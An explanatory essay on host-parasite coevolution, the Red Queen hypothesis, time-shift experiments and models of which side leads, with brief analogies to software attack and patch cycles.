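# Adaptation speed and who leads in contests between attackers and defenders, from parasites and hosts to software and AI

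## What does it mean to be ahead in a contest between adapting opponents?

Parasites, which live on or inside a host organism and feed at its expense, tend to have much shorter lives than their hosts. A bacterium that divides once an hour goes through more than 200,000 generations in the roughly 25 years of one human generation, and in any of them a variant better suited to the host may appear and spread. Computer security has a similar imbalance. An attacker can change a hacking tool, test it, and change it again within a day, while the hospital under attack may need weeks to install a single fix on all its machines.

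*Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus*, a study of a tapeworm and the small fish it infects, describes the conventional assumption in biology that parasites lead their hosts because they have shorter generation times, larger populations and more offspring. *Gene flow and adaptive potential in a generalist ectoparasite* explains that fast reproduction should put parasites ahead by giving them greater evolutionary potential, which is a population's capacity to adapt. It adds that the assumption sometimes fails, because parasites often travel poorly and their populations can crash, and both reduce their genetic variation. The argument that the faster side stays ahead applies almost unchanged to software, where an attacker who can try ten things while the defender tries one ought to find something that works.

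Testing the idea takes a clearer notion of what "ahead" means, and that turns out to depend on the kind of contest.

### Coevolution and the Red Queen

Coevolution occurs when two populations each adapt in response to the other. Fast hares escape foxes more often and leave more young, so hares get faster over the generations. Slow foxes then go hungry, so foxes get faster too. The mix of fast and slow animals in each population shifts, even if no single animal changes.

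The most famous idea about coevolution came out of the fossil record. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published plots of how long groups of related organisms had survived before dying out. Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen’s Red Queen Hypothesis*, writes the pattern as an exponential decay:

N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) the number left after time t, and δ the extinction rate. Van Valen found that δ stays roughly constant within a group, so half the remaining species disappear in every period of length ln 2/δ, however long they have already lasted. At a rate of 0.1 per million years, half are gone after 6.9 million years and half of the remainder after another 6.9 million. The rate differs between groups. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, according to *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010), a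 close reading of Van Valen's paper on the science blog Occam's Typewriter.

This is odd, because if adaptation makes a species better at surviving, a lineage with fifty million years of adaptation behind it should be harder to kill off than a new one. Van Valen proposed that a large part of any species' environment consists of other species, which also adapt. One species' gain is a loss to the others, and over time the gains and losses roughly cancel. His Red Queen hypothesis is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

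The fossil half of the argument has been more contested than the coevolutionary half. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) call the law of constant extinction controversial, but they describe as very influential the broader idea that conflict between species can keep evolution going with no change in climate or terrain. Solé proposes a limit to that idea, in which coevolution may dominate over short periods while climate and the movement of continents matter more over long ones.

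Biologists use the name "Red Queen" for two different things, as Lively (2024) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*. Van Valen used it for the extinction of whole lineages. In 1982 Graham Bell reused it for something much quicker, the rise and fall of genetic types within a host population and its parasites. "Fluctuating selection" is the less confusing term for Bell's cycles.

Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis does not imply a leader in either sense. It requires that both sides keep adapting and that neither gains on average. This could be true whether a fast parasite is slightly ahead of a slow host or slightly behind it.

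### Arms races and cycles

In an arms race, both sides accumulate lasting improvements. Camellia fruits have a tough wall around their seeds, and a weevil bores through the wall with its snout. Thicker walls keep out more weevils, so weevils with longer snouts gain an advantage, which in turn favours trees with even thicker walls. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* (Råberg, Alacid and colleagues, 2014) describes the genetic changes as a series of sweeps, in which one useful mutation after another spreads until practically every individual carries it.

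Brockhurst and colleagues list several ways an arms race can end or reverse. The two sides may settle into a stable balance, or one may drive the other extinct. If the drawbacks of extreme traits outweigh their benefits, both sides may also evolve less extreme ones. Brockhurst and colleagues see hints of such a reversal in poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them, because in some places the strength of the poison and the snakes' resistance to it no longer match.

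Under fluctuating selection, types rise and fall in cycles, without such a build-up, because parasites do best on whichever host type is common. Suppose most of the snails in a lake share one genotype (genetic make-up). A parasite genotype that can infect them has plenty of hosts, so it spreads. If infected snails have fewer offspring, their type becomes rarer, and another type, which the parasites had rarely infected, takes its place. Parasites that can infect the new type then multiply. Lively describes the parasite population as tracking the host population with a time lag, and stresses that the parasites select against a type only because it is common. A host type that did badly last decade can therefore do well in this one without changing.

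Which pattern appears depends a good deal on how infection works. Råberg and colleagues contrast two simple genetic schemes. Under matching alleles, the change that lets a parasite infect one host type shuts it out of another. No parasite is best against every host, so the advantage keeps shifting and the populations cycle. The gene-for-gene scheme allows a parasite genotype that infects every host. If this versatility has no drawback, selection favours the genotype everywhere and it sweeps through the population. If it does have a drawback, for instance because the versatile parasite transmits less well from each host, some cycling can return.

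Brockhurst and colleagues describe a further pattern, a chase, in which the victim evolves away from its exploiter in one of many possible directions and the exploiter follows. Their example is the lodgepole pine and the crossbill, a bird that eats its seeds. The shapes of their cones and bills have evolved differently in different places. Real contests mix these patterns. The review *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* notes that a cycle can look like steady change in one direction if researchers observe it only briefly.

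In an arms race along one scale, "ahead" has close to its everyday meaning. The snout is either long enough to get through the wall or too short, and a parasite with the longer reach today would also have beaten the hosts of a century ago. Under fluctuating selection there is no such scale, and a parasite population may do very well against the present hosts but badly against their great-grandparents. A lead therefore has to mean a lead over the opponent as it is now, rather than progress since some starting date, because a side can make a great deal of progress and still fall behind.

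### The vocabulary of software attacks

An invented example illustrates most of the terms used in software contests. A program for viewing photographs reads a number at the start of each file and sets aside that much memory for the picture, but never checks whether the number is right. This missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. An attacker makes a photograph with a number that is too small, so the extra data spills into neighbouring memory and the computer runs the attacker's instructions. The altered photograph is an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. The company that makes the program then adds the check in a new version, a change called a patch.

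If attackers send out the doctored photograph before the company has a patch, the flaw is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to deal with it. Even a careful defender is in a poor position, since there is no patch to install yet.

A patch protects a computer only after the owner installs it. Owners may first have to find out which machines run the program, test that the new version does not break anything else, and wait for a time when they can restart the machines. The patch cycle is the whole process from learning of the flaw to having the fix on every system that needs it. Attackers can start using the flaw at any point in this process, so security researchers also track the time-to-exploit, the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation.

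Iteration time is how long one side needs to try something, learn the result and try again. It is a rough counterpart to generation time, the average time between an organism's birth and that of its offspring. The attacker with the photograph may have an iteration time of an hour. A defender's engineers may also write and test code within hours, although their patch cycle takes a month. Comparing the attacker's hour with the defender's month therefore compares a single attempt with the whole process of delivering a patch.

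### Speed, lead and harm

When people infer that the faster side is ahead, they conflate three quantities: how often a side can change, how well its current form does against the opponent's current form, and how much damage results.

Speed is the number of chances to change in a given time, and it does not determine how much changes at each chance. A standard illustration from biology is the life-dinner principle, which Brockhurst and colleagues cite for contests between predators and prey. A fox that loses the chase misses a meal, while a rabbit that loses it dies. Selection is therefore stronger on rabbits, and they could adapt more per generation than foxes even if the two bred at the same rate. The result of each attempt matters in security too. An attacker who rewrites a malicious file forty times a day makes no progress if every version relies on a flaw that the target patched last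 month.

A side is ahead when it performs better against its opponent than it would if neither had an edge. The lead can change hands over time. Biologists often test for local adaptation, in which parasites do better on hosts from their own location than on hosts from elsewhere. If they find it, they infer that the hosts are losing. Lively rejects this inference in *Self- / Non-Self-Recognition and Local Adaptation* (2024), a chapter on parasites of freshwater snails. In computer simulations of host-parasite cycles, the change in the hosts' average fitness (roughly, how many offspring they leave) alternates between positive and negative. The change in the parasites' fitness is exactly opposite, and both average out at zero over time. A parasite can be locally adapted while its hosts are, at that moment, gaining fitness. Nuismer, in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom*, also distinguishes local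 adaptation from being ahead, and builds a separate index to measure who is ahead.

Harm is the loss a victim suffers when an attack succeeds. Biologists call the loss of fitness from infection virulence, and it varies enormously. The snail parasite in Lively's chapter is a worm that sterilizes its host by replacing the reproductive tissue. Råberg and colleagues measured infection and host population growth separately in a single-celled alga and its parasite, and found that infection did not always stop the population from growing. In some flasks the parasite infected a few cells early on but failed to establish itself, and the algae kept multiplying exponentially. Similarly, an attacker who breaks into a computer that holds nothing of value has beaten the defence, but the owner loses only an afternoon dealing with it.

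A made-up example shows how much the three can differ. A host population has two types, A and B, each of which breeds true. Every host meets one parasite. Type a parasites infect only A hosts, and type b parasites infect only B hosts. The parasites breed ten times for every host generation. If half the parasites were type a and half type b, they would infect 50% of the hosts whatever the mix of hosts, so 50% can stand for parity. In this example, though, type b has died out, 70% of the hosts are A, and an infected host loses 5% of its offspring. The parasites therefore infect 70% of the hosts and are well ahead.

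A hosts now leave slightly fewer young than B hosts, so their share shrinks. After 33 host generations, both their share and the infection rate are down to 30%. The parasites have gone from 20 points above parity to 20 points below it, despite having had 330 generations to respond. Their speed never changed, but it didn't help them because there were no type b parasites for selection to favor.

Speed starts to matter once a few parasites are type b. Suppose one parasite in a million is type b, and a parasite that fails to infect a host leaves no offspring. Type b can infect 70% of the hosts and type a only 30%, so the ratio of b to a grows by a factor of 7/3 each parasite generation. Type b becomes the majority after 17 parasite generations, which is less than two host generations, and the parasites are ahead again.

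The harm parasites do also depends on how severely each infection reduces the host's reproduction, so neither their speed of adaptation nor their lead is enough to predict it. When the parasites infected 70% of the hosts, the host population lost 3.5% of its offspring, and when they infected 30%, it lost 1.5%. But if infection sterilised the host, as it does in Lively's snails, a population with 30% of its hosts infected would lose 30% of its offspring in that generation. That is more than eight times the loss caused by the milder parasite when its lead was greatest.

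## How do biologists measure whether host or parasite is ahead?

In the made-up population of A and B hosts, an infection rate of 50% meant that neither side was ahead, so the rate showed which side led. Real populations have no such benchmark. The share of water fleas infected in a laboratory test, say 65%, depends on how many spores the experimenter put in each jar as well as on how well the parasites match their hosts. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, since a disease may become more common over a summer because the parasites became better at infecting or because the hosts became worse at resisting.

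Biologists can separate these possibilities by holding one side fixed. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers did this with the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. They infected one reference line of rabbits with virus strains from different years and compared the death rates. They also tested wild rabbits from different years against reference strains of the virus. Such tests show how much each side has changed, but not which is ahead.

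To tell which side is ahead, biologists compare how well a parasite does against the hosts it lives with and against hosts of the same species from another place or time.

### Swapping opponents between places

In a cross-infection experiment, biologists collect hosts and parasites from at least two places and expose each group of hosts to each group of parasites under the same conditions. They often breed the hosts in the laboratory first, so that a mother's poor diet in one lake does not pass for weak resistance in her young. Invented results for two lakes might look like this:

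| | Northern hosts | Southern hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Northern parasites | 60% infected | 40% infected |
| Southern parasites | 50% infected | 70% infected |

The parasites infect an average of 65% of hosts from their own lake and 45% of hosts from the other lake, so their local adaptation is 20 percentage points. Biologists need the whole grid to establish this. Southern parasites infect 70% of southern hosts, but a biologist who tested only northern parasites might conclude that southern hosts are more resistant in general.

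If the parasites did worse at home than away, that would suggest the hosts had evolved resistance to the parasites they usually meet. Finding no difference is much harder to interpret. A 1998 experiment by Ebert and colleagues on the water flea *Daphnia magna* and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* found no local adaptation, even though the hosts varied a good deal in their resistance. The populations lived very far apart, and Gandon and colleagues suspect that the usual theory, which assumes some movement between populations, did not apply to them.

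The design uses space as a stand-in for time. If host and parasite types rise and fall in cycles, and the cycles in different lakes are out of step, then sampling many lakes in one week catches many stages of the cycle, and the average over lakes resembles the average over a long period in one lake. Sampling only two lakes, or only one season, may not be enough. *Local adaptation of both plant and pathogen* (2025), a study that planted switchgrass from different regions at each other's sites and let the local rust fungi infect it, warns that one year of data may not predict the pattern of local adaptation.

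Arms races cause a different problem. If the populations in every lake went through the same series of improvements, parasites from the most advanced lake would do best everywhere, and it would matter little whether their hosts were local. Local adaptation can still appear if populations improve in different ways, for example through different genes.

### Swapping opponents between dates

Gaba and Ebert (2009), in *Time-shift experiments as a tool to study antagonistic coevolution*, describe a more direct test, in which researchers match a population from one time with its opponent from the same time and from other times. This requires living samples from the past, which microbiologists can collect by freezing part of a culture every few days. Outside the laboratory, the method works best for organisms whose seeds, eggs or spores can be revived years later.

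The experimenter revives hosts and parasites from several dates and tests every combination. A parasite is "past" if it was sampled before the host, "contemporary" if it was sampled on the same date, and "future" if it was sampled later. The number of tests grows quickly. In *Oxidative stress constrains evolution of bacteriophage host-range diversity*, Meynard-Doumenc, Lamy-Besnier and colleagues (2026) planned 1,728 pairings for samples from only three days. They used three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. For each pairing, they put a drop of phage on a layer of bacteria, left it overnight and recorded whether the phage had killed the bacteria under the drop.

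This design can separate what hosts and parasites each contribute to a shared outcome, such as the spread of a disease (*A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model*, 2025). If later parasites infect the same hosts more often, the parasites have changed, and if later hosts resist the same parasites better, the hosts have changed.

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey ran a well-known version of the experiment in 2002 with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage. They let the two evolve together, regularly transferring part of the culture to fresh food. Gandon and colleagues report that phages from two transfers earlier (about 14 bacterial generations) infected the bacteria less well than phages from the same time did, and phages from two transfers later infected them better. Buckling and Rainey also compared samples many more transfers apart, and infectivity kept rising the later the phages were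 taken.

An arms race should produce such a steady rise, since later phages carry more of the accumulated improvements. But the rise does not show which side is ahead, because the curve would slope upward whether phages infected 80% of contemporary bacteria or 20%. An arms race also has no obvious infection rate that counts as parity.

### Water fleas from the mud

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, found a different pattern in nature. They studied *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, which both leave dormant stages in pond mud. They took two sediment cores from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and cut them into slices 2 cm thick. Each slice covered two to four years, and the deepest was roughly 29 to 39 years old.

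The researchers hatched water fleas from the eggs in each slice of mud and recovered the parasites by exposing other water fleas to the mud. They first grew all the parasites for a cycle in living hosts, so that old spores would not do badly simply because of their age. They then exposed the hosts from each slice to parasites from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above, and checked for infection after just over three weeks.

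Past parasites infected about 55% of the hosts on average, contemporary parasites 65% and future parasites 57%. The parasites therefore did best against hosts of their own time, and infection rates were eight to ten percentage points lower when the parasites came from a few years earlier or later. This is hard to explain as a simple arms race, in which the future parasites should have done best.

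The evidence is modest. The overall effect of the time shift was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.05). Contemporary parasites beat past ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested, and future ones at 11. The pattern was clearer in the first of the two experiments, which used three parasite isolates per slice. The second used one isolate per slice and showed no significant overall effect. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that isolates from the same slice differ so much that a single isolate represents the slice poorly.

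They also found that the parasites' ability to infect hosts from their own time showed no trend over the decades, while the harm from each infection grew. More recent parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction more. Someone who judged the contest by this harm would have concluded that the parasites were steadily pulling ahead.

### A model of the lag

Why would parasites do best against hosts of their own time? Gandon and colleagues answer this with a small model of fluctuating selection. As with the A and B hosts, there are two types of host and two of parasite, here called red and blue, and parasites infect only hosts of their own colour. Let h(t) be the share of hosts that are red at time t, and p(t) the share of parasites that are red. Both go up and down around one half:

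h(t) = 1/2 + A sin(Bt)

p(t) = 1/2 + A′ sin(Bt − C)

A and A′ are the sizes of the two swings. B sets how fast they cycle, so a full cycle takes T = 2π/B. C is the parasites' lag behind the hosts, expressed as an angle. A full cycle is 2π, so a lag of π/2 is a quarter of a cycle.

When a host and a parasite meet at random, infection follows if both are red or both are blue. The chance of this is

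hp + (1 − h)(1 − p) = 1/2 + 2(h − 1/2)(p − 1/2)

The right-hand side is above one half when red is the majority type on both sides or the minority type on both sides. Putting in the two waves gives

infectivity at time t = 1/2 + 2AA′ sin(Bt) sin(Bt − C)

The product of the two sines equals half of cos C − cos(2Bt − C). Over a full cycle the second cosine is positive as much as it is negative, so it averages to zero, which leaves

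mean infectivity = 1/2 + AA′ cos C

Parity is again one half, so the parasites are ahead on average when cos C is positive, meaning they lag the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle. If they lag by between a quarter and half a cycle, they are behind, because their most common type is usually one that has already become rare among the hosts.

If A = A′ = 0.3, the red share swings between 20% and 80% in both hosts and parasites. If a full cycle lasts 40 host generations, mean infectivity is 0.564 when parasites lag by five generations (C = π/4), exactly 0.5 at ten (π/2), and 0.436 at fifteen (3π/4). Even with no lag, it would reach only 0.59, because there are always some hosts of the other type.

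The parasites in this model always follow the hosts, but they can still be ahead if their lag is a small enough fraction of the cycle. A lag of five generations puts them ahead when the cycle takes 40 generations, but behind when it takes 15. Gandon and colleagues list stronger selection on the parasite, shorter generations and greater genetic variation among the factors that could keep the lag short.

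Some field evidence suggests that parasites lag behind their hosts. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025) describes a study in which researchers collected phages every month for six months from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees. The phages were most infectious to bacteria from the same time or the recent past, as would be expected if parasites follow their hosts closely.

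### How a single date can mislead

Infectivity varies around the averages above. With a lag of five generations in a 40-generation cycle, its mean is 0.564, but it ranges from 0.474 to 0.654. It drops below one half whenever the hosts' majority has switched colour and the parasites' majority has not yet followed. This lasts five generations and happens twice per cycle, so the parasites are behind for ten generations out of 40. A biologist who sampled once, at a random moment, would have a one in four chance of naming the wrong leader. The chance is the same with a lag of fifteen generations, although the hosts then lead on average.

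Sampling many places helps only if their cycles are not synchronized. If two lakes follow the same cycle at the same time, parasites from either lake do equally well on both sets of hosts. A cross-infection experiment then shows no local adaptation, even if the parasites are well ahead in both lakes.

Time-shift experiments avoid this problem because they compare a population with its own past and future, but their results depend heavily on the size of the shift. If the experimenter takes parasites from D generations after the hosts (or before them, when D is negative), the formula becomes

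mean infectivity = 1/2 + AA′ cos(C − BD)

The table applies it to the parasites with the five-generation lag. The contest is the same in every row, and only the experimenter's choice of dates changes.

| Shift in each direction | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generations | 0.500 | 0.564 | 0.590 | An arms race |
| 20 generations | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.436 | Cycles, with the parasites ahead |
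| 40 generations | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 | No coevolution |

The top row shows why short time shifts cannot distinguish the two kinds of coevolution. Future parasites do better in an arms race because they have accumulated more improvements, but they also do better over a short stretch of a cycle because they have had time to catch up with the hosts in the test. The time shifts have to be long enough for the cycle to turn. Gandon and colleagues note that several early experiments on bacteria and phages covered only two transfers in each direction, which is too few.

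The same pair of species can also change from one pattern to the other. According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, short experiments with *P. fluorescens* and its phage produced arms races, but one of about sixty rounds shifted to fluctuating selection as the fitness disadvantages of resistance grew. Gandon and colleagues had suggested that such a shift could happen because the first mutations to spread may be useful against almost any opponent. Once every individual has them, the remaining mutations help against some opponents at the expense of others, and those can cycle.

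For the water fleas, the model gives a fairly specific conclusion. Contemporary parasites can do better than both past and future ones only if

C/π < D/T < 1 − C/π

No value of D satisfies this when C is π/2 or more. So if the pond followed the model, a peak at the present means that the parasites lagged by less than a quarter of a cycle and were ahead. The evidence for their lead is that they did better against their contemporaries than against hosts from a few years earlier or later. The 65% infection rate alone would not have shown this, because the model's 50% parity does not apply to real jars of water fleas. A dip at the present, with past and future parasites both doing better, would suggest that the hosts were ahead.

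Decaestecker and colleagues had explained the peak somewhat differently. Each of their slices mixed some 10 to 20 generations of water fleas, and they concluded from a simulation that this mixing had changed the pattern. In single simulated generations, parasites from the near future were the most infectious, as in the top row of the table. Averaging over 11 generations moved the peak to contemporary parasites.

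Gandon and colleagues disagree about the cause. In both the experiment and the simulations, a thicker slice also meant a longer time shift, because the comparison was always with the next slice. Their model treats the two separately. Pooling samples over a window of length G multiplies every departure from one half by

[sin(BG/2) / (BG/2)]²

This factor is never negative, so it only flattens the curve and cannot turn a rise into a peak. The peak appeared because the shift between slices had become long enough. Pooling over half a cycle shrinks the parasites' lead from 0.064 to about 0.026, and pooling over a full cycle removes it. Thicker slices therefore make a real lead harder to detect.

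The curve also separates the speed of adaptation from the lead. Its height at a shift of zero shows who is ahead, and its slope there shows how quickly the parasites are adapting to their current hosts. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* applies this measure of speed to viruses and antibodies. In the red and blue model, the slope is AA′B sin C. For a given cycle, it is steepest when the lag is exactly a quarter of the cycle, where neither side is ahead. Parasites with a shorter lag have a larger lead and a shallower slope, because their types already match the hosts fairly well and selection has less to correct.

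### Time-shift studies from 2025 and 2026

The red and blue model gives both sides the same kind of dynamics, but recent experiments suggest that this is too simple. In *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community*, Erdos, Padfield and colleagues (2025) studied two soil bacteria. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* releases substances that benefit *Variovorax*, which slows the growth of *P. fluorescens*. They grew the two together for ten weeks (60 to 70 generations), either as a pair or with three other species. They then tested the two species against each other in all nine combinations of original strains, week 6 samples and week 10 samples.

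*Variovorax* became better at exploiting *Pseudomonas*, much as in an arms race. *Pseudomonas* became more resistant to the week-6 *Variovorax*, but it lost resistance to the original version and gained none against the week-10 version, which looks more like fluctuating selection with a lag. When the species had evolved separately, the same tests showed no sign of coevolution, so the pattern did not come merely from bacteria adapting to life in a flask. The evidence was stronger in the five-species communities than in the pairs, where the key statistical test narrowly missed significance (P = 0.067). Erdos and colleagues say that confirming the fluctuating pattern would take more than three time points.

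Researchers sometimes disagree on what fluctuating selection should look like when hosts are paired with parasites from their own time. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* (2025) set out to test the prediction that bacteria under fluctuating selection resist contemporary phages best. Decaestecker and colleagues had found the reverse in their pond and also attributed it to fluctuating selection. Both can be right, because in the phase-lag model, given a suitable time shift, the present is a low point for parasites that lag by more than a quarter of a cycle and a high point for those that lag by less.

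Viruses provide an example of a low point. Their own parasites, called defective interfering particles, are damaged copies of a virus that can reproduce only by using an intact copy in the same cell. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* (Muthupandiyan and Yin, 2026) describes earlier time-shift experiments in which a virus resisted particles from its own time but was vulnerable to those from later and from the distant past, which means the virus was ahead when it was sampled.

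Muthupandiyan and Yin modeled this contest with viruses and particles that each have a range of traits, where particles interfere most with viruses whose traits resemble their own. Depending on the model's settings, the two coexist, the particles die out, both die out, or the particles chase the virus endlessly through the possible traits. The endless chase was most likely when interference was moderate. Very strong interference made one or both populations collapse, which ended the contest.

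A third party can also affect which side leads. Castledine, Szczutkowska and colleagues (*Short-term antagonism between bacteriophages and macrophages decreases with bacteria-phage coevolution*, 2026) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with two phages for six days, with or without macrophages, immune cells that swallow microbes. Without macrophages, the phages became more infectious over time, while the share of resistant bacteria stayed around 30%. With macrophages, that share rose from 29% to 58%, and the phages did not become more infectious. By day 6, 57% of the bacteria in flasks with macrophages resisted phages from the same day, compared with 22% in flasks without them.

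The genetic data don't fit the idea that the phages evolved faster without macrophages. One of the two phages showed no mutations, and the other had changed more in the flasks with macrophages, where infectivity did not rise. A change in the mixture of phages may be part of the explanation. Sequencing found the unmutated phage in four of the six cultures without macrophages but in only one of the six with them. A time-shift experiment measures how well a whole population performs, which can improve when the proportions of existing types change, even if no new variant appears.

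The difference in resistance also had little effect on the number of bacteria. On day 2, before resistance had diverged, flasks with both phages and macrophages held about 300 times as many bacteria as flasks with phages alone. From day 3 onward, the two groups did not differ significantly in number, even though by the end the bacteria in one group were more than twice as likely to resist the phages around them.

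## Does a shorter generation time put the parasite ahead?

In the phase-lag model, parasites are ahead if they follow their hosts closely enough, and breeding quickly seems to help them do that. A parasite with short generations goes through more rounds of selection per host generation and produces more mutants. These are separate effects, and they can have opposite effects on whether the parasite is ahead.

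### More selection and more mutants

In the example with A and B hosts, one round of selection multiplied the ratio of better-matched parasites to the rest by 7/3. If parasites breed ten times per host generation, ten rounds multiply that ratio by about 4,800, so a type that was rare when a host was born can be in the majority before that host reproduces.

The parasites also get more chances to produce a type they lack. If one newborn parasite in a million has switched type, a steady population of a million produces about one switched parasite per parasite generation, or about ten per host generation.

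Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, worked out how much this helps. They modeled two opposed populations, here parasites and hosts, with two types each. Parasites do well when their type matches the hosts', and hosts do well when it doesn't. Mutations are so rare that each population nearly always consists of a single type. Parasites that match their hosts stay ahead until a host mutant of the other type appears and spreads. The parasites then stay behind until they produce a matching mutant.

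Let r be the rate at which parasite mutants arrive, divided by the rate at which host mutants arrive. If both populations have N members and face selection of strength w, then

time ahead ÷ time behind = (1 + Sr) / (S + r), where S = (1 + w)^(N−1)

When r is 1, the ratio is 1 and neither side leads on average. When selection is strong enough to make S much larger than r, the ratio is close to r, so parasites whose mutants arrive ten times as often are ahead about 10/11 of the time, or 91%. With populations of 50 and w = 0.05, S is only about 11, and the same parasites are ahead 84% of the time.

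The best argument that a shorter generation time puts the parasite ahead is that it supplies mutants faster. Mutants arrive at a rate equal to the mutation rate per birth divided by the generation time, so breeding ten times as fast has the same effect on that rate as mutating ten times as often.

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, found something similar for cells and the microbes inside them, where neither can live without the other. When they lengthened the host's generation by some factor and cut the microbes' mutation and migration rates by the same factor, the long-run outcome did not change. In their model, the microbes' short generations matter only because they bring extra rounds of mutation and migration. But Lynch and colleagues also assume that a new microbe type either takes over a host cell or vanishes from it within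 the host's lifetime, so extra rounds of selection have little effect.

The advantage can also be slow to appear. In calculations with more frequent mutation, Veller and colleagues gave one population a generation time ten times as long as its opponent's. After 50 generations, that population was at only a slight disadvantage. The disadvantage became much clearer in the long run, once the starting mix of types no longer mattered. Differences in population size and in the strength of selection had larger effects early on.

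### How fast selection can use up variation

In 2002 Sylvain Gandon and Yannis Michalakis found a case in which short generations hurt the parasite. They analyzed a metapopulation, a set of separate populations that occasionally exchange migrants. They varied each species' population size, mutation rate and migration rate, and the parasite's generation time, to see when the parasites would become locally adapted.

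Larger numbers of mutants or migrants generally promoted local adaptation, but a shorter parasite generation time did not always do so. When genetic variation was scarce, shorter generations strengthened selection on the parasites, which reduced their capacity to adapt to evolving hosts.

Selection favours parasites that do well on the present hosts. A type that suits few of those hosts declines, and the more rounds of selection there are before the hosts change, the more likely that type is to disappear, even though the parasites may need it later.

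To illustrate this with the A and B hosts, suppose there are two separate populations of 10,000 parasites, each half type a and half type b. Parasites in the slow population breed once per host generation, and those in the fast population breed ten times. For five host generations, 70% of the hosts are A. Then, to keep the arithmetic simple, the hosts switch all at once to 70% B. As before, a parasite that fails to infect a host leaves no offspring.

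While A hosts are common, each parasite generation multiplies the ratio of b to a by 3/7. By the time of the switch, the slow parasites have been through five generations and still include about 140 of type b. Among the fast parasites, the expected number of type b falls below one after 11 generations, little more than one host generation. The table gives the share of hosts each population infects. In the last column, one in a thousand offspring switches type.

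| Time | Slow parasites | Fast parasites, no new mutants | Fast parasites, frequent mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the hosts switch | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Just after | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 host generation later | 31% | 30% | 67% |
| 5 host generations later | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 host generations later | 69% | 30% | 70% |

The fast parasites with no new mutants did very well until the hosts changed, but then they had no variants with which to adapt. In the other fast population, frequent mutation maintained fewer than 20 type b parasites at any time, but that was enough for the population to recover within one host generation. Both populations went through the same number of rounds of selection, so the difference between them came entirely from the supply of mutants.

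Slow breeding only delays the loss of type b. If the hosts had stayed mostly A for 11 generations or more, the slow parasites would probably have lost it too.

In this example, if one offspring in a million switches type, the worst speed is an intermediate one, fast enough to eliminate the rare type but too slow to replace it quickly. The fast parasites wait an average of 100 of their own generations, or ten host generations, for a new type b, which is twice as long as the slow parasites take to return to parity. Parasites that bred 100 times per host generation would wait only one host generation on average, and would usually recover before the slow ones did.

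A larger population also shortens the wait, since more births produce more mutants. A bacterium with billions of cells in each host should seldom be short of mutants for long, while a worm or a louse with a few thousand individuals might be. The population crashes mentioned in *Gene flow and adaptive potential in a generalist ectoparasite* would push even a fast-breeding parasite towards the middle column of the table. According to the same study, a parasite with many host species faces more diffuse selection from each of them, so it may also adapt less to any one host in each generation.

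This is consistent with Veller and colleagues' findings, because in their rare-mutation case each population has lost its alternative type before the next mutant arrives. Extra rounds of selection then have no variation to remove, so short generations can only help. Gandon and Michalakis's result matters for populations that still have rare types and cannot easily replace them.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

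Counting generations also leaves out how much is at stake in each encounter. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle, arguing that prey should be ahead of their predators because prey have more at stake. In 1982 Dawkins added the rare-enemy principle, which favors predators. If foxes are rare, most rabbits never meet one, so being slow seldom harms a rabbit, whereas every fox has to catch rabbits.

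McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, weighed these two principles against each other. In their first model, each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, and a proportion p of them succeed. There are R prey for every predator. Prey die from other causes at rate m and predators at rate M, while b measures how sensitive predators are to hunger. The total death rates are

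prey: m + ap/R

predators: M + b/(ap)

The term ap/R represents the rare-enemy principle, since a large R means each prey animal faces few attacks. The life-dinner principle enters through b, because a small b means predators can miss many meals before they starve.

McLean and colleagues measure selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in p (a fall for prey, a rise for predators). Their formulas show that selection is stronger on whichever species has the larger share of its deaths caused by the contest, through predation for prey and hunger for predators.

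Suppose a = 1, p = 0.5, b = 0.1, and both m and M are 1. With one prey animal per predator, predation causes 33% of prey deaths and hunger causes 17% of predator deaths, so selection is twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts. With ten prey per predator, predation causes only about 5% of prey deaths, while hunger still causes 17% of predator deaths, so selection is three and a half times as strong on the predators. Selection is equally strong on both at 2.5 prey per predator, and stronger on the predators above that ratio. In nature, prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot.

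If prey died only from predation and predators died only from hunger, selection would be equally strong on both, no matter how well the predators coped with missed meals.

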